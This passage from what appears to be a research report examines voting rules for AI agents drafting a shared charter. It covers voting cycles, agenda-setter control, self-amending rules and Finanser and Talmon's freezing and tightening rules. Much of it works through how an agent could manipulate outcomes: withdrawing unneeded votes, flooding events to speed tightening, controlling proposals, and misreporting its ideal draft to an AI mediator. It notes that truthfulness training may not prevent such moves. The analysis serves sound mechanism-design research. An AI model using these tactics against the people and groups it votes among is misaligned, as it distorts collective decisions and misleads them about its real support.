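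Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that this limit is exact. If there are T drafts, a stable one exists at every profile if and only if the required number of votes exceeds (T − 1)/T of the voters. When there are at least as many drafts as agents, only unanimity meets this condition. Six agents choosing among six drafts therefore need all six votes, and three optional paragraphs already allow eight drafts.

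The required majority is smaller when the charter consists of numbers and preferences are convex, meaning that no blend of two options is worse than both. Greenberg showed that a charter with m numbers then needs a majority of more than m/(m + 1). Ten agents need seven votes for a charter with two numbers and eight for one with three. A majority of this size guarantees that a stable charter exists, but not that a series of amendments will reach it.

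All of these thresholds protect against the worst possible preference profile. A community whose agents mostly agree may have a stable document under simple majority rule, but it can't be sure of this in advance without knowing their preferences.

### The advantage of the first text

If the ten agents raise the requirement to eight votes, the cycle of four can no longer happen, but the final charter then depends on the first draft. If the first draft is A, it stays, although seven agents prefer D. If the first draft is D, C replaces it, B replaces C, and B stays, although seven agents prefer A.

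A high threshold therefore gives an advantage to whoever writes the first text and lets a minority keep a text it likes. Any three agents can block a change under the eight-vote rule, and any one agent can under unanimity.

The first text may also be blank, as in the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues, where a simple majority was enough to add a rule. If adding a rule had required unanimity, a single agent that benefited from having no rules could have kept the constitution empty. When rules are hard to add, a blank first text favors agents that prefer to have none.

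*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) says supermajority requirements serve to protect the existing text from accidental majorities and to stop it from cycling. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) illustrates a drawback of these requirements. It models a parliament in which the larger party has 55 percent of the partisan support and neither party can reach a two-thirds threshold alone. Once there are enough independent members, the parliament passes almost nothing.

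Agents that think ahead may not need such a high threshold. Suppose the three-agent charter is A, and agent 3 considers proposing C, its favourite. Agents 1 and 2 could then replace C with B, which agent 3 likes less than A. If agent 3 expects this, it has a reason not to propose C. By the same reasoning, B or C can also survive if it is the current charter.

Pongou and Tondji (2020) study voters of this kind in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*. In their model, sponsors can amend or withdraw a proposal before the final vote. If no voter is indifferent between any two options, simple majority rule guarantees a stable outcome, however many options there are. This stability is weaker than Greenberg's because a majority still prefers another draft and is held back only by what it expects to happen next. An agent that looks only one vote ahead, or thinks it can prevent the next change,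 may restart the cycle.

### The order of the votes

A cycle also gives power to whoever decides the order of the votes. Many legislatures, including the US Congress and the British and Swedish parliaments, use the amendment procedure, in which two drafts face each other and the winner faces the next draft on a list, until the list ends. Each draft in the three-agent example wins under one of the possible orders, even if everyone votes sincerely.

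The outcome depends on the voting procedure as well as the order of the drafts. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compares the amendment procedure with the successive procedure, which France, Germany, Spain and many other European countries use. Under the successive procedure, voters consider one draft at a time and adopt it if a majority prefers it to all the remaining drafts. With the order A, B, C, the agents reject A because only agent 1 prefers it to both B and C. They then adopt B, which agents 1 and 2 prefer to C. With the same order and the same sincere votes, the amendment procedure produces C.

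Software can quickly find an order that makes a chosen draft win, if there is one. But when Bredereck and colleagues tested real voting data, they found that such an order rarely existed. One likely reason is that a draft that beats every other wins the amendment procedure under any order. Controlling the order is therefore most useful when there is a cycle, and a person or agent who can add new drafts may be able to create one.

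### Control of the proposals

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered someone who controls which proposals come to a vote. If the voters look only at the vote in front of them, this person can lead them along a cycle to almost any outcome. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that voters often can't resist this person even when they see where the proposals are heading.

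In their model, one participant, the agenda setter, makes all the proposals but does not vote. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the setter proposes a draft, and the voters choose by majority between it and the current draft. Their main example has four drafts, which the setter ranks W>X>Y>Z. The voters rank them as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
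| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Draft Z is in force, and all three voters prefer it to W. With three rounds, the setter can still get W adopted by proposing Y, then X, then W.

Working backwards from the last round shows why the voters accept this. In that round, the setter proposes the draft it likes best among those that a majority prefers to the current one. That draft is Y if Z is in force, X if Y is in force, and W if X is in force. With two rounds left, starting from Z therefore leads to X in the end, and starting from Y leads to W.

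The first vote is formally between Y and Z, but in effect it decides between W and X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so Y passes. Voter 1 supports Y, the option it likes least, because rejecting Y would lead to X, which it likes less than W. The voters can't agree to keep Z, because voters 2 and 3 would accept Y in the last round.

This works in general if, for every draft except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that the setter then gets its favourite from any starting point, as long as the number of rounds is at least the number of drafts minus one. When a charter sets three or more numbers and everyone judges it by its straight-line distance from their ideal, almost every set of ideals meets the condition on preferences. This is true even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something very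 different.

A high threshold does little to protect voters when a charter divides a resource, such as computing time. In each round, the setter can write a draft that takes time from the voters whose support it doesn't need and gives a little more to the rest. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, the setter can take everything within n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. With nine voters, that is three rounds if a proposal needs six votes and nine rounds if it needs eight. The result holds for every rule under which no single voter can block a proposal.

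The setter's power depends on a known last round. Without one, the setter in the example can get no further than Y. Voters 2 and 3 reject X because, if it passed, the setter would go on to propose W, which they like less than Y. A community that sets a deadline for finalizing its document may therefore give more power to whoever controls the proposals.

Making the setter publish its proposals in advance can also help. In the example, the best outcome it can then get is X. Keeping subjects separate helps too. If a single number already lies between the median voter's ideal and the setter's, the setter can't move it closer to its own ideal, but it gains power when it can combine that number with other matters or with payments.

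### Drafts that cost almost nothing

Writing a bill takes time, which limits how many options members of a human legislature vote on. Language models remove most of this limit. In *Habermolt* (2026), where AI representatives deliberate for people, one request to a model produces 15 candidate statements, each meant to appeal to a different coalition, and the agents rank all of them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) treats the set of possible statements as so large that software can explore it only by sampling.

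Having more drafts makes a stable one less likely. With three agents and three drafts, majority preferences form a cycle at only 12 of the 216 profiles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that for three or more voters, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of options grows. The probability that some option beats all the others approaches zero, and with three voters it roughly halves each time the number of options quadruples.

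They assume that each voter's ranking is drawn independently at random from the same distribution, in which some rankings may be more likely than others. Rankings of real drafts may be more orderly, especially if the drafts differ mainly in one respect.

A single new draft can also unsettle a stable text. If D did not exist in the ten-agent example, A would be stable under the 70 percent rule, since only five agents prefer C to A and only three prefer B to A. Seven agents would prefer D to A, and once one of them writes it, the cycle of four becomes possible. Nobody may think of D when drafting is slow, but an agent that can generate and test thousands of drafts is more likely to find it.

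The same search helps an agenda setter find drafts that both it and a majority prefer to the current text. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* uses language models to look for texts that a majority prefers to the status quo. The method is meant to help communities agree, but an agent could use it and keep only the compromises that suit its principal.

Allowing every agent to propose prevents one agent from controlling all the proposals. Niranjani and colleagues cap the number of amendments each agent may propose, and in *NomicLaw* (2025) every agent writes one rule per round. Such limits also make it harder for one agent to flood the vote with drafts. These limits work only if the community can tell which agents are really separate.

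*Propose or Vote* (2025) goes further by barring any agent that makes a proposal from voting. When the options lie along a line, this procedure picks the proposal that would beat every other proposal in a head-to-head vote, but it can't pick an option that nobody proposes.

An experiment by Niranjani and colleagues shows how much it can matter which rules are proposed. In a game where agents could pay to punish those who contributed too little to a common pool, an automated search outside the group found a constitution that relied on punishment. It scored 0.472 on a measure of the group's stability, compared with 0.376 when the agents wrote their own rules. In 30 runs across three games, the agents never proposed such a rule, so they never got to vote on one. But when the researchers changed the game so that contributions destroyed value, the agents' own rules did better than the imposed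 constitution.

### Voting on the voting rule

A threshold or a limit on proposals protects a document only if the agents can't easily repeal that threshold or limit. If the document contains its own voting rule, they can vote to change the rule too.

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, calls a voting rule self-maintaining if a vote held under that rule would never replace it with another. The model covers yes-or-no decisions. Each voter judges a rule by how likely it is to produce the decision they want, given what voters expect future votes to be about.

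Suppose three agents use majority rule and expect each agent to be equally likely to want yes or no on any future question, independently of the others. An agent gets its way unless both of the others disagree with it, so its chance of getting its way is 3/4. Someone then proposes a new rule under which a motion passes if agent 1 or agent 2 supports it. Under this rule, agent 1 always gets its way when it wants yes and gets it half the time when it wants no, so its chance is still 3/4. The same is true of agent 2, but agent 3's chance falls to 1/2.

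Agents 1 and 2 are indifferent, so they might both vote for the new rule, and it would pass by two votes to one. Agent 1 could then pass any motion alone, including one that makes it a dictator and raises its chance of getting its way to 1. Majority rule would become a dictatorship in two rounds of voting, without any agent voting against its preferences.

Gafni proved that, if agents have these expectations and may vote either way when they are indifferent, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. The theorem covers all yes-or-no rules under which extra support never defeats a motion and a unanimous vote decides the outcome. These rules are all strategy-proof in any single vote, so a strategy-proof rule is not necessarily self-maintaining.

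The result depends on how indifferent agents vote. If they always vote to keep the existing rule, the three agents' majority rule is self-maintaining whatever expectations they share about future votes. In larger groups, only three kinds of rule pass this test: dictatorship, majority rule among three fixed voters with everyone else ignored, and rules under which one voter has a veto but needs the support of at least one of certain partners to pass a motion. A majority vote among six equal agents therefore fails the test.

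A rule passes a less demanding test if it would survive under at least one set of shared expectations. Every weighted majority rule passes this test. A community's voting rule may therefore last for years and then fail when the agents start to expect different questions to come up.

More encouragingly, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson found in 2004 that simple majority rule is the only stable voting rule when a rule governs its own amendment. But they compared only rules that treat all voters alike, so their result doesn't cover the step that gave agents 1 and 2 special powers. A community could try to get the same protection by forbidding unequal voting rules, but it would also have to protect that ban from repeal.

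Agents that look ahead may also reject the first change. Agent 2 would be worse off if agent 1 became a dictator, so it has a reason to keep majority rule even though the first change alone would not harm it. For groups of four and five, Gafni found rules that stay in place only if voters reason this way.

Another solution is to use one rule for ordinary decisions and a stricter one for changing that rule. With an odd number of agents, majority rule for ordinary decisions is self-maintaining under any shared expectations if changing it requires unanimity and indifferent agents keep the existing rule. Messner and Polborn (2004), in *Voting on Majority Rules*, found that people might themselves choose a stricter rule for the future. In their model, older voters are more opposed to reforms because they have less time to enjoy the benefits, and when voters choose the majority required for future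 reforms, they choose a supermajority. AI agents may have no similar reason to restrict their later choices.

Gafni doubts that a stricter amendment rule offers enough protection, because ordinary votes can also decide budgets, appointments and emergency powers. Under the agents' charter, a simple majority might be unable to change the voting rule but still able to take away the computing time that an opponent needs in order to vote.

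## Voting rules built to make a document settle

A community can also slow changes by making its voting rule stricter as drafting goes on, or by ignoring all votes after a certain point. Finanser and Talmon studied both options for a document that agents can edit at any time, with constitutions as the main application.

### Drafting without rounds

In their model, every action is an event consisting of an agent, a paragraph and a vote. The vote is +1 for approval, −1 for disapproval, or 0 if the agent withdraws an earlier vote. Proposing a paragraph counts as approving it. Agents can change their votes as often as they like, and an agent's stance on a paragraph is its latest vote. The document is an unordered set of paragraphs, which suits a list of rules better than a text whose clauses build on one another.

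Finanser and Talmon measure an agent's satisfaction by the share of its votes that the document matches. Suppose an agent has approved of three paragraphs and disapproved of a fourth. If the document contains two of the three and leaves out the fourth, it matches three of the agent's four votes, so the agent's satisfaction is 3/4. The community's satisfaction is the sum of all agents' satisfaction.

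If an agent has voted on N paragraphs, each of its votes has weight 1/N. Under the relative majority rule, the document includes a paragraph if its approvals have more total weight than its disapprovals. If the weights are equal, the document may include the paragraph or leave it out.

Finanser and Talmon prove that a rule always maximises the community's total satisfaction if and only if it is a relative majority rule. Each paragraph adds the weight of its approvals to this total if it is included, and the weight of its disapprovals if it is left out. The total is therefore highest when the heavier side wins on every paragraph.

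### Why current votes are not enough

Finanser and Talmon call a rule stable if, whatever has happened so far, some further series of events would fix the document so that no later events could change it. This differs from the stability of a document, which depends on the voters' preferences. A fixed document must stay the same whatever votes the agents cast, even votes against their own preferences. But the definition requires only that the agents could reach such a document, not that they will.

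No relative majority rule is stable. Suppose a series of events had fixed the document permanently. If every agent then voted against one of its paragraphs, all the weight would be against that paragraph and it would drop out. If the document were empty, every agent could approve the same paragraph, and it would enter. Since only relative majority rules always maximise satisfaction, no stable rule can do so.

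A second theorem covers every rule that scores each paragraph using only the agents' current votes and includes the paragraphs whose scores reach a fixed threshold. The score could be the percentage of approvals. The theorem also requires the rule to be versatile, meaning that any set of paragraphs can become the document after some series of events. Without this condition, a rule that always returned an empty document would count as stable.

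Suppose a rule of this kind were both versatile and stable. Some series of events would then fix the document at a text P₁. If every agent then withdraws all its votes, the current votes are as blank as they were at the start. Because the rule is versatile, some series of events that begins with no votes leads to a different text, P₂. If the agents now go through that series, their current votes end up the same as they would have without the earlier history, so the rule must return P₂. This contradicts the assumption that the document was fixed at P₁.

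The proof assumes that agents can withdraw everything and start again, whether or not they would want to. If agents have fixed, separable preferences, vote sincerely on every paragraph and run out of new paragraphs to propose, the document stops changing even under a relative majority rule. It can also stop changing because nobody returns to it. *Habermolt*, the platform where AI representatives rank candidate statements, has no automatic closing date and recomputes the winner after every change. But of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one.

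A rule can avoid the theorem by using the history of events as well as the current votes. Finanser and Talmon give an example that stops counting as soon as any agent withdraws a vote on one designated paragraph, and includes every paragraph that received a vote before then, even a vote against it. This rule is versatile and stable, but it would be a bad way to write a constitution because any agent could end the drafting at once and agents could not vote against a paragraph without adding it to the document.

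### Freezing and tightening

More practical rules use the history to measure how far drafting has progressed. A freezing rule, which Finanser and Talmon call "harsh", counts votes only up to a cutoff, such as the first 100 events or the first seven changes to the document.

A tightening or "smooth" rule never stops counting, but it lowers the scores of disputed paragraphs over time. If a paragraph's ordinary score is x, its adjusted score is

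x·e^(−tα(1−x)),

where t measures progress, for example by the number of events so far, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the rule tightens. In the versions that Finanser and Talmon tested, the document includes a paragraph if its adjusted score is at least 1/2.

In their example, three agents approve a paragraph and two disapprove, so x = 0.60. With α = 0.1, the adjusted score after 16 events is 0.60 × e^(−16 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.60 × e^(−0.64), or about 0.316. The paragraph is no longer in the document, although a majority still supports it.

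The next table shows how the approval a paragraph needs rises when α = 0.1.

| Events so far | Share of approvals needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 75% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 150 | 96% |
| 300 | 98% |

If 20 agents have voted on a paragraph, 19 approvals are enough through the 128th event, but the paragraph needs all 20 after that.

Finanser and Talmon leave the theory of tightening rules to future work, but the formula implies that these rules are not stable as they define stability. If every voter approves a paragraph, x = 1 and the adjusted score stays at 1 no matter how many events have occurred. If every voter disapproves, the score is 0. The agents can therefore always add or remove a paragraph by voting unanimously.

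Unlike a supermajority requirement for amendments, tightening doesn't protect the existing text. The rising standard applies to paragraphs already in the document, so a paragraph can drop out without anyone changing their vote on it. If disagreements persist, the document settles partly by losing its disputed paragraphs.

### What the simulations found

Finanser and Talmon compared the rules in three kinds of simulation. They measured stability as the share of events that left the document unchanged, and satisfaction as the average across agents with at least one current vote.

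In the simplest simulation, 20 agents acted at random for 300 events. At each turn, an agent was equally likely to propose a paragraph, vote on one or withdraw a vote. Rules based only on current votes gave high satisfaction but low stability, and freezing rules gave the reverse. Under tightening rules, stability rose and satisfaction fell as the run went on.

The next simulation placed paragraphs on a line from 0 to 1. Each agent approved the paragraphs within its own interval and disapproved of the rest. If fewer than a fifth of the existing paragraphs lay in its interval, the agent proposed a new one there. When most agents had similar views, the best rules gave high stability and moderate satisfaction. When the agents formed two camps, some rules achieved higher satisfaction but lower stability.

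The rules also produced documents of very different lengths. The table gives the average number of paragraphs after 300 events.

| Agents | Current votes only | Freezing | Tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of views | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Two camps | 53.7 | 4.1 | 13.8 |
| Random votes | 55.0 | 5.9 | 25.4 |
| Views spread evenly | 93.4 | 6.5 | 32.8 |

These averages combine many settings of each type of rule, and the lengths varied widely between settings. Some of the instability also comes from how the simulated agents behave. In the first simulation they withdraw votes at random, and in the second an agent withdraws its vote whenever it returns to a paragraph it has already voted on. Agents with settled views would have no reason to withdraw votes in these ways.

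The third simulation used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to play agents writing a city's climate policy. Each agent had an age, sex and level of education drawn from Israeli population data, and a position on climate policy ranging from active resistance to proactive action. On its turn, an agent saw the current vote counts, its own votes and the document, then proposed a paragraph or voted. To keep agents in character, the software showed each one three sample policies meant to match its position. The samples didn't always match closely; in the one exchange the paper prints, an agent assigned to active resistance received samples describing balanced or minimal policies.

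Finanser and Talmon ran this simulation with 20 agents for 150 or 250 events and with 40 agents for 250, repeating each setting five times. Longer runs and more agents both led to higher satisfaction but a less stable document.

In a shorter run of 50 events, a paragraph needed 70 percent approval from those who voted, so it could pass with very few votes. A paragraph on community gardens passed 12 to 5, and one on keeping current agricultural practices failed 5 to 4. A third, on gardening workshops, passed 3 to 0, although 17 of the 20 agents did not vote on it.

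The simulation can't show whether the agents voted sincerely. Their instructions were to act consistently with their profiles, but also to "determine the optimal strategic action". The satisfaction measure uses only the votes, so it counts a strategic vote as the agent's real view.

### Withdrawing votes that are not needed

Finanser and Talmon point out that an agent can abuse a freezing rule, but don't analyse whether their rules are strategy-proof. The analysis and examples in the rest of this discussion of their rules are this report's own unless another source is named.

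Suppose three agents with separable preferences vote on four paragraphs. All three want p, q and r, but only agent 1 wants s. If everyone votes on everything, each vote has a weight of 1/4, and s fails by 1/4 to 1/2.

Agent 1 can do better by withdrawing its votes on p, q and r. Agents 2 and 3 still support those paragraphs and nobody opposes them, so they stay in the document. Agent 1's vote on s now has a weight of 1, so s passes by 1 to 1/2 even though agents 2 and 3 both voted against it.

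| | p, q and r, each | s |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes on everything | 3/4 to 0, included | 1/4 to 1/2, left out |
| Agent 1 withdraws three votes | 1/2 to 0, included | 1 to 1/2, included |
| Agent 2 also withdraws three votes | 1/4 to 0, included | 1 to 5/4, left out |

Agent 2 can respond in the same way, as the last row shows. No agent can then get a better result by changing only its own votes. The document is the same as under sincere voting, but judging by the votes, only agent 3 now appears to care about p, q and r. If agent 3 also withdrew its votes on them, three paragraphs that everyone wants would have no support, and whether they were included would depend on how the software breaks ties.

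None of these results is a tie, so every rule that always maximises satisfaction must produce them. Therefore, no such rule is strategy-proof, even if all preferences are separable. By Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou's theorem, a strategy-proof rule would have to decide each paragraph using only the votes on that paragraph, but under these rules an agent's weight on s depends on how many other votes it has cast.

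Agent 1's one remaining vote is truthful. It has hidden its support for three other paragraphs, but it hasn't claimed to oppose them, so training an agent never to make false statements might not prevent this manipulation.

An agent can also reduce the weight of other agents' votes. Suppose agent 1 keeps its four votes but proposes five new paragraphs that agents 2 and 3 dislike. Once they have voted against all five, agent 1 withdraws its support for those paragraphs. Agents 2 and 3 now have nine votes each, so their combined weight against s is 2/9, less than agent 1's 1/4, and s passes. They can regain their weight by withdrawing their votes on the five paragraphs, but agent 1 could then approve those paragraphs again.

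In *Satisfaction Approval Voting*, Brams and Kilgour (2010) proposed the same weighting for electing committees. Each voter has one vote, which is divided equally among the candidates the voter approves. They recognised that voters must then choose between concentrating their vote and spreading it. For elections with three candidates and two seats, they examined the 19 situations in which one ballot could change the outcome. Approving only the favourite and approving the top two helped the voter in about the same number of situations, so the better choice depends on the other ballots.

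In committee elections, dividing votes discourages a group from running several near-identical candidates to win extra seats. This benefit matters less for a document with no fixed number of paragraphs, because a duplicate paragraph doesn't take another's place.

*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies a closely related manipulation, in which a voter falsely opposes an option that is sure to win. Suppose three voters all want option a on one issue but x, y and z respectively on another. A rule that tries to satisfy the least satisfied voter might choose a and x. If voter 2 pretends to oppose a, only a and y together appear to give every voter a favourite on at least one issue. The rule then chooses a and y, and voter 2 gets its true favourite on both issues.

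Lackner and colleagues proved that voters can gain by free-riding under every rule in two large families that include this one, except the rule that picks the option with the most approvals on each issue. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) reports a similar pattern for committee elections. Of the rules it covers, only plain approval voting, which counts every approval fully, meets any of its conditions for strategy-proofness.

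Lackner and colleagues studied free-riding under rules that decide issues one after another. A false vote on an early issue can leave the voter worse off later, and working out whether it will help is computationally hard. In their simulations, free-riding carried a significant risk of loss, although gains were more common.

Withdrawing votes under relative majority is easier and safer. If the other votes stay the same, removing a vote that a paragraph doesn't need can only add weight to the agent's remaining votes. The agent needs to know only the current counts and the weights of the other agents' votes, and it can restore its vote if the paragraph is at risk of losing. The main danger is that several agents withdraw at once, just before voting closes.

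A community can prevent this manipulation by giving every vote the same weight, though the result may not maximise satisfaction as Finanser and Talmon measure it. It can instead require every agent to vote on every paragraph, which also makes the weights equal. People would find this tiring, but AI agents can read and vote on hundreds of paragraphs.

### Voting early and adding events

Finanser and Talmon note that if a rule freezes the document after seven events, one agent can use all seven and shut out the others. For example, agent 1 could propose seven paragraphs before anyone else acts. Each would have one approval and no disapprovals, so agent 1 would have written the whole charter. Software can submit events in a fraction of a second, so the fastest agent may decide what the document says.

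Even if nobody floods the system, a limit on the total number of events makes events scarce. An agent that uses one on a paragraph that will pass anyway leaves one fewer for paragraphs still in dispute. Its best votes therefore depend on how many events remain and how the other agents will use them. Freezing the document after a set number of changes is no safer, because an agent can use up the changes by repeatedly adding and removing a paragraph of its own.

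Freezing the document at a fixed time avoids these problems. Suppose voting closes at noon on Friday, every vote has the same weight, and a paragraph needs a majority of the votes cast on it. An agent with separable preferences then can't do better than to have its sincere votes in place at closing time, as long as the other agents don't change their votes in response to its own. Secret ballots can prevent such responses.

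Proposals should close before voting does. Otherwise an agent could propose a paragraph one second before noon and get it adopted by one vote to none. A minimum number of approvals would also help, and Finanser and Talmon include one in some of their rules. The minimum should count only approvals. If it counted all votes, a vote against a paragraph could bring the total up to the minimum and get the paragraph adopted.

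Tightening rules that measure progress by events reward a different kind of manipulation, in which an agent adds events to make the rule tighten sooner. Suppose four of five agents support a paragraph and α = 0.1. The paragraph stays in the document until the 23rd event and drops out at the 24th. After 16 events, its one opponent can remove it by approving a trivial paragraph and then withdrawing the approval, four times in all, which adds eight events. The four supporters can't save the paragraph unless the opponent changes its vote.

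Sincere agents also face a dilemma under this rule. At the 23rd event, any further vote, even on an unrelated paragraph, will remove the paragraph that four agents support. A supporter that also wants to approve another paragraph may do better not to vote for it. Counting proposed paragraphs instead of events doesn't help, because agents can propose paragraphs they don't want. If the rule tightens with elapsed time instead, no agent can speed it up.

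### Compromises between coalitions

These rules choose among paragraphs that agents have written separately. Another approach is to search for compromise drafts that agents with different aims can support together. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) represents each agent's ideal draft as a point and assumes that the agent approves any draft closer to that point than the status quo is.

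The agents form coalitions around drafts they approve. In a compromise move, someone suggests a new draft to two coalitions, and the members who approve it leave to form a coalition around it. The move is allowed only if the new coalition is larger than each of the two old ones. This guarantees that the process ends. If we list the coalition sizes from largest to smallest, each move puts a larger size ahead of the two old ones, so the same list can never come back.

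Elkind and colleagues prove that if any point in ordinary space can be a draft, the process always ends with a coalition of the greatest possible size. With n agents it takes at most nⁿ moves, and some sequence gets there in at most n² + 1. *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* (2022) shows that a badly ordered process can take a number of moves that grows as fast as 2^(√n/2). For a large community, choosing the order well could therefore save a great deal of time.

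The guarantee fails for documents made up of optional paragraphs. Suppose the charter is empty, there are three possible paragraphs, and agents judge a draft by how many paragraphs they would have to add or remove to reach their ideal.

| Agent | Ideal charter | Current coalition supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | p |
| 2 | q | q |
| 3 | p and q | q |
| 4 | r | r |
| 5 | p and r | r |

Agents 1, 3 and 5 all prefer a charter containing only p to an empty one, so p has majority support. But these agents belong to three different coalitions, and no two of those coalitions can form a larger one, so the process stops with no coalition of more than two agents. A compromise among all three coalitions would solve the problem here. With four paragraphs, guaranteeing success requires allowing compromises among up to five coalitions. For any number of paragraphs d, where d is at least three, it requires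 allowing compromises among at least d coalitions.

Even a successful process may not produce a stable document. It finds a draft that as many agents as possible prefer to the status quo, but a majority may still prefer another draft to that one. If the community adopts the draft and starts again, majority votes may cycle among drafts.

### Drafts written by an AI mediator

Elkind and colleagues don't specify where the compromise drafts come from. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon use a language model to write them. Their software turns each text into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers meant to capture its meaning, so it can measure the distance between texts.

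The mediator picks a coalition and the one closest to it, then averages the embeddings of their drafts, giving the larger coalition more weight. A version of GPT-3.5 writes ten sentences that combine the drafts, and the mediator proposes the one whose embedding is closest to the average. Agents decide whether to join, and the process ends when a coalition contains a majority. Unlike in the original model, an agent may move to a smaller coalition, and some agents sometimes accept a draft that is further from their ideal than the status quo.

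Briman and colleagues tested this with between 10 and 1,000 simulated agents, whose ideal texts were sentences of up to 15 words about dealing with global warming. Across three prompts, the average number of rounds the mediator needed ranged from 4.8 to 5.5. The average was 7.5 when the model wrote only one sentence for each proposal, and 41.8 when the model wrote a random sentence.

Some runs had not finished after 10,000 rounds. This happened only when agents rejected every draft that was no closer to their ideal than the status quo, and could leave a coalition only if enough of its members approved. But with this approval rule, the final compromise was closer on average to its supporters' ideal texts.

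The results show that the mediator can find sentences that score well on embedding distance, but not that agents would agree to them after reading them. The simulated agents judge a text by its distance from their ideal, and the mediator chooses proposals by the same kind of distance. Real agents may disagree sharply about texts with similar embeddings, such as a clause that permits expulsion and one that forbids it. Single sentences are also much easier to combine than constitutions with connected clauses.

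### Misstating an ideal draft

Briman and colleagues assume the mediator knows every agent's ideal text, and they leave misreporting to future work. But if the mediator averages the texts agents report, an agent can gain by exaggerating, just as it can when a group sets a limit by taking the mean.

Suppose three agents want to replace a 14-hour limit on reservations. Agent 1's ideal is 4 hours and agent 2's is 8. If the mediator approaches these two first and both are honest, it proposes 6. Both accept, and since they are a majority, the process ends. If agent 1 claims its ideal is 0, the mediator proposes 4. Agent 2 still accepts, because 4 is closer to its ideal than 14 is, so agent 1 gets its true ideal.

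With a mediator, however, exaggeration can backfire, because the other agents can reject the proposal. If the current limit were 11 hours, agent 2 would accept 6 but reject 4, so agent 1 would lose the compromise by making a false report.

An agent can misreport its approvals as well as its ideal. It might reject a draft it prefers to the status quo, hoping the mediator will offer a better one, but then the others might form a majority without it. Elkind and colleagues assume that agents reveal their support truthfully, but acknowledge that they might not. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) warns that misrepresented opinions could also distort the statements AI mediators write for human groups, and calls for research into what a rational strategy would be in that setting.

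A mediator that combines many ideal drafts at once could replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) explains that a single voter can move an average any distance, while even a colluding minority can move the geometric median only a limited distance. But the paper proves that the geometric median is not strategy-proof in general, even approximately. The geometric median wouldn't help a mediator that combines only two drafts, because the geometric median of two points with unequal weights is the heavier one, so the larger coalition's draft would win unchanged.

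The mediator could instead take the median of each of the 512 numbers separately. This would be strategy-proof if agents ranked texts by straight-line distance and every list of 512 numbers corresponded to a possible text. But most lists don't correspond to any text, so the mediator would have to choose the nearest text it could find. A small change in one number might then lead it to choose a text that differs in many other numbers, and an agent could again gain by misreporting its ideal.

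## Whether a language model has preferences to report

An agent that tells a mediator its ideal limit is 0 hours has misreported only if it has some other ideal. The examples so far have assumed that each agent has an ideal limit. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem likewise assumes that every voter has a single, complete and transitive ranking of the drafts before the vote.

A ranking is complete if it covers every pair of drafts, and transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A sincere ballot matches the agent's ranking, so we can't call a ballot sincere or false if the agent has no complete and transitive ranking.

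Ballots that require a full ranking hide this problem. An agent might choose draft A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate questions, but if it has to list the drafts in order, any list it gives will be complete and transitive. Researchers therefore usually ask models about two options at a time and check whether the answers fit a ranking.

### Where a ranking could come from

A principal can supply the agent's ranking. If agent 2's principal tells it to rank B first, C second and A last, the theorem applies to that ranking whether or not the underlying model has preferences of its own. But principals rarely give such complete instructions. Someone who asks for a fair charter hasn't said whether an auction is fairer than priority for urgent tasks, so the agent has to decide.

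When a principal's instruction is vague, an agent often falls back on a disposition left by training. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments without telling them how much risk to accept. All twelve avoided risk, but the strength of this tendency varied almost fourfold. Two principals who give the same vague instruction to agents built on different models may therefore get different votes.

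Developers can also deliberately train a preference into a model. Buchanan and Foster further trained one model towards two target attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched the targets. Instructions in a prompt may work less well. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, told five models to answer survey questions as people from particular countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised for the task, the ratio was still 1.94. If an agent is told to vote as its principal would, it may therefore report a ranking that is neither the principal's nor clearly its own.

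Agents can also form opinions during the discussion. If the discussion ends before voting starts, the theorem applies to the rankings the agents hold at that point. If they discuss and vote at the same time, as in a document they can edit at any moment, an agent's ranking may change between casting a ballot and judging the result. Whether the ballot helped the agent then depends on which ranking we use.

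### Evidence that models choose consistently

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A), compared with the quarter expected if each answer were decided by a coin toss.

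The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, giving every outcome a score. These scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60 percent of the time.

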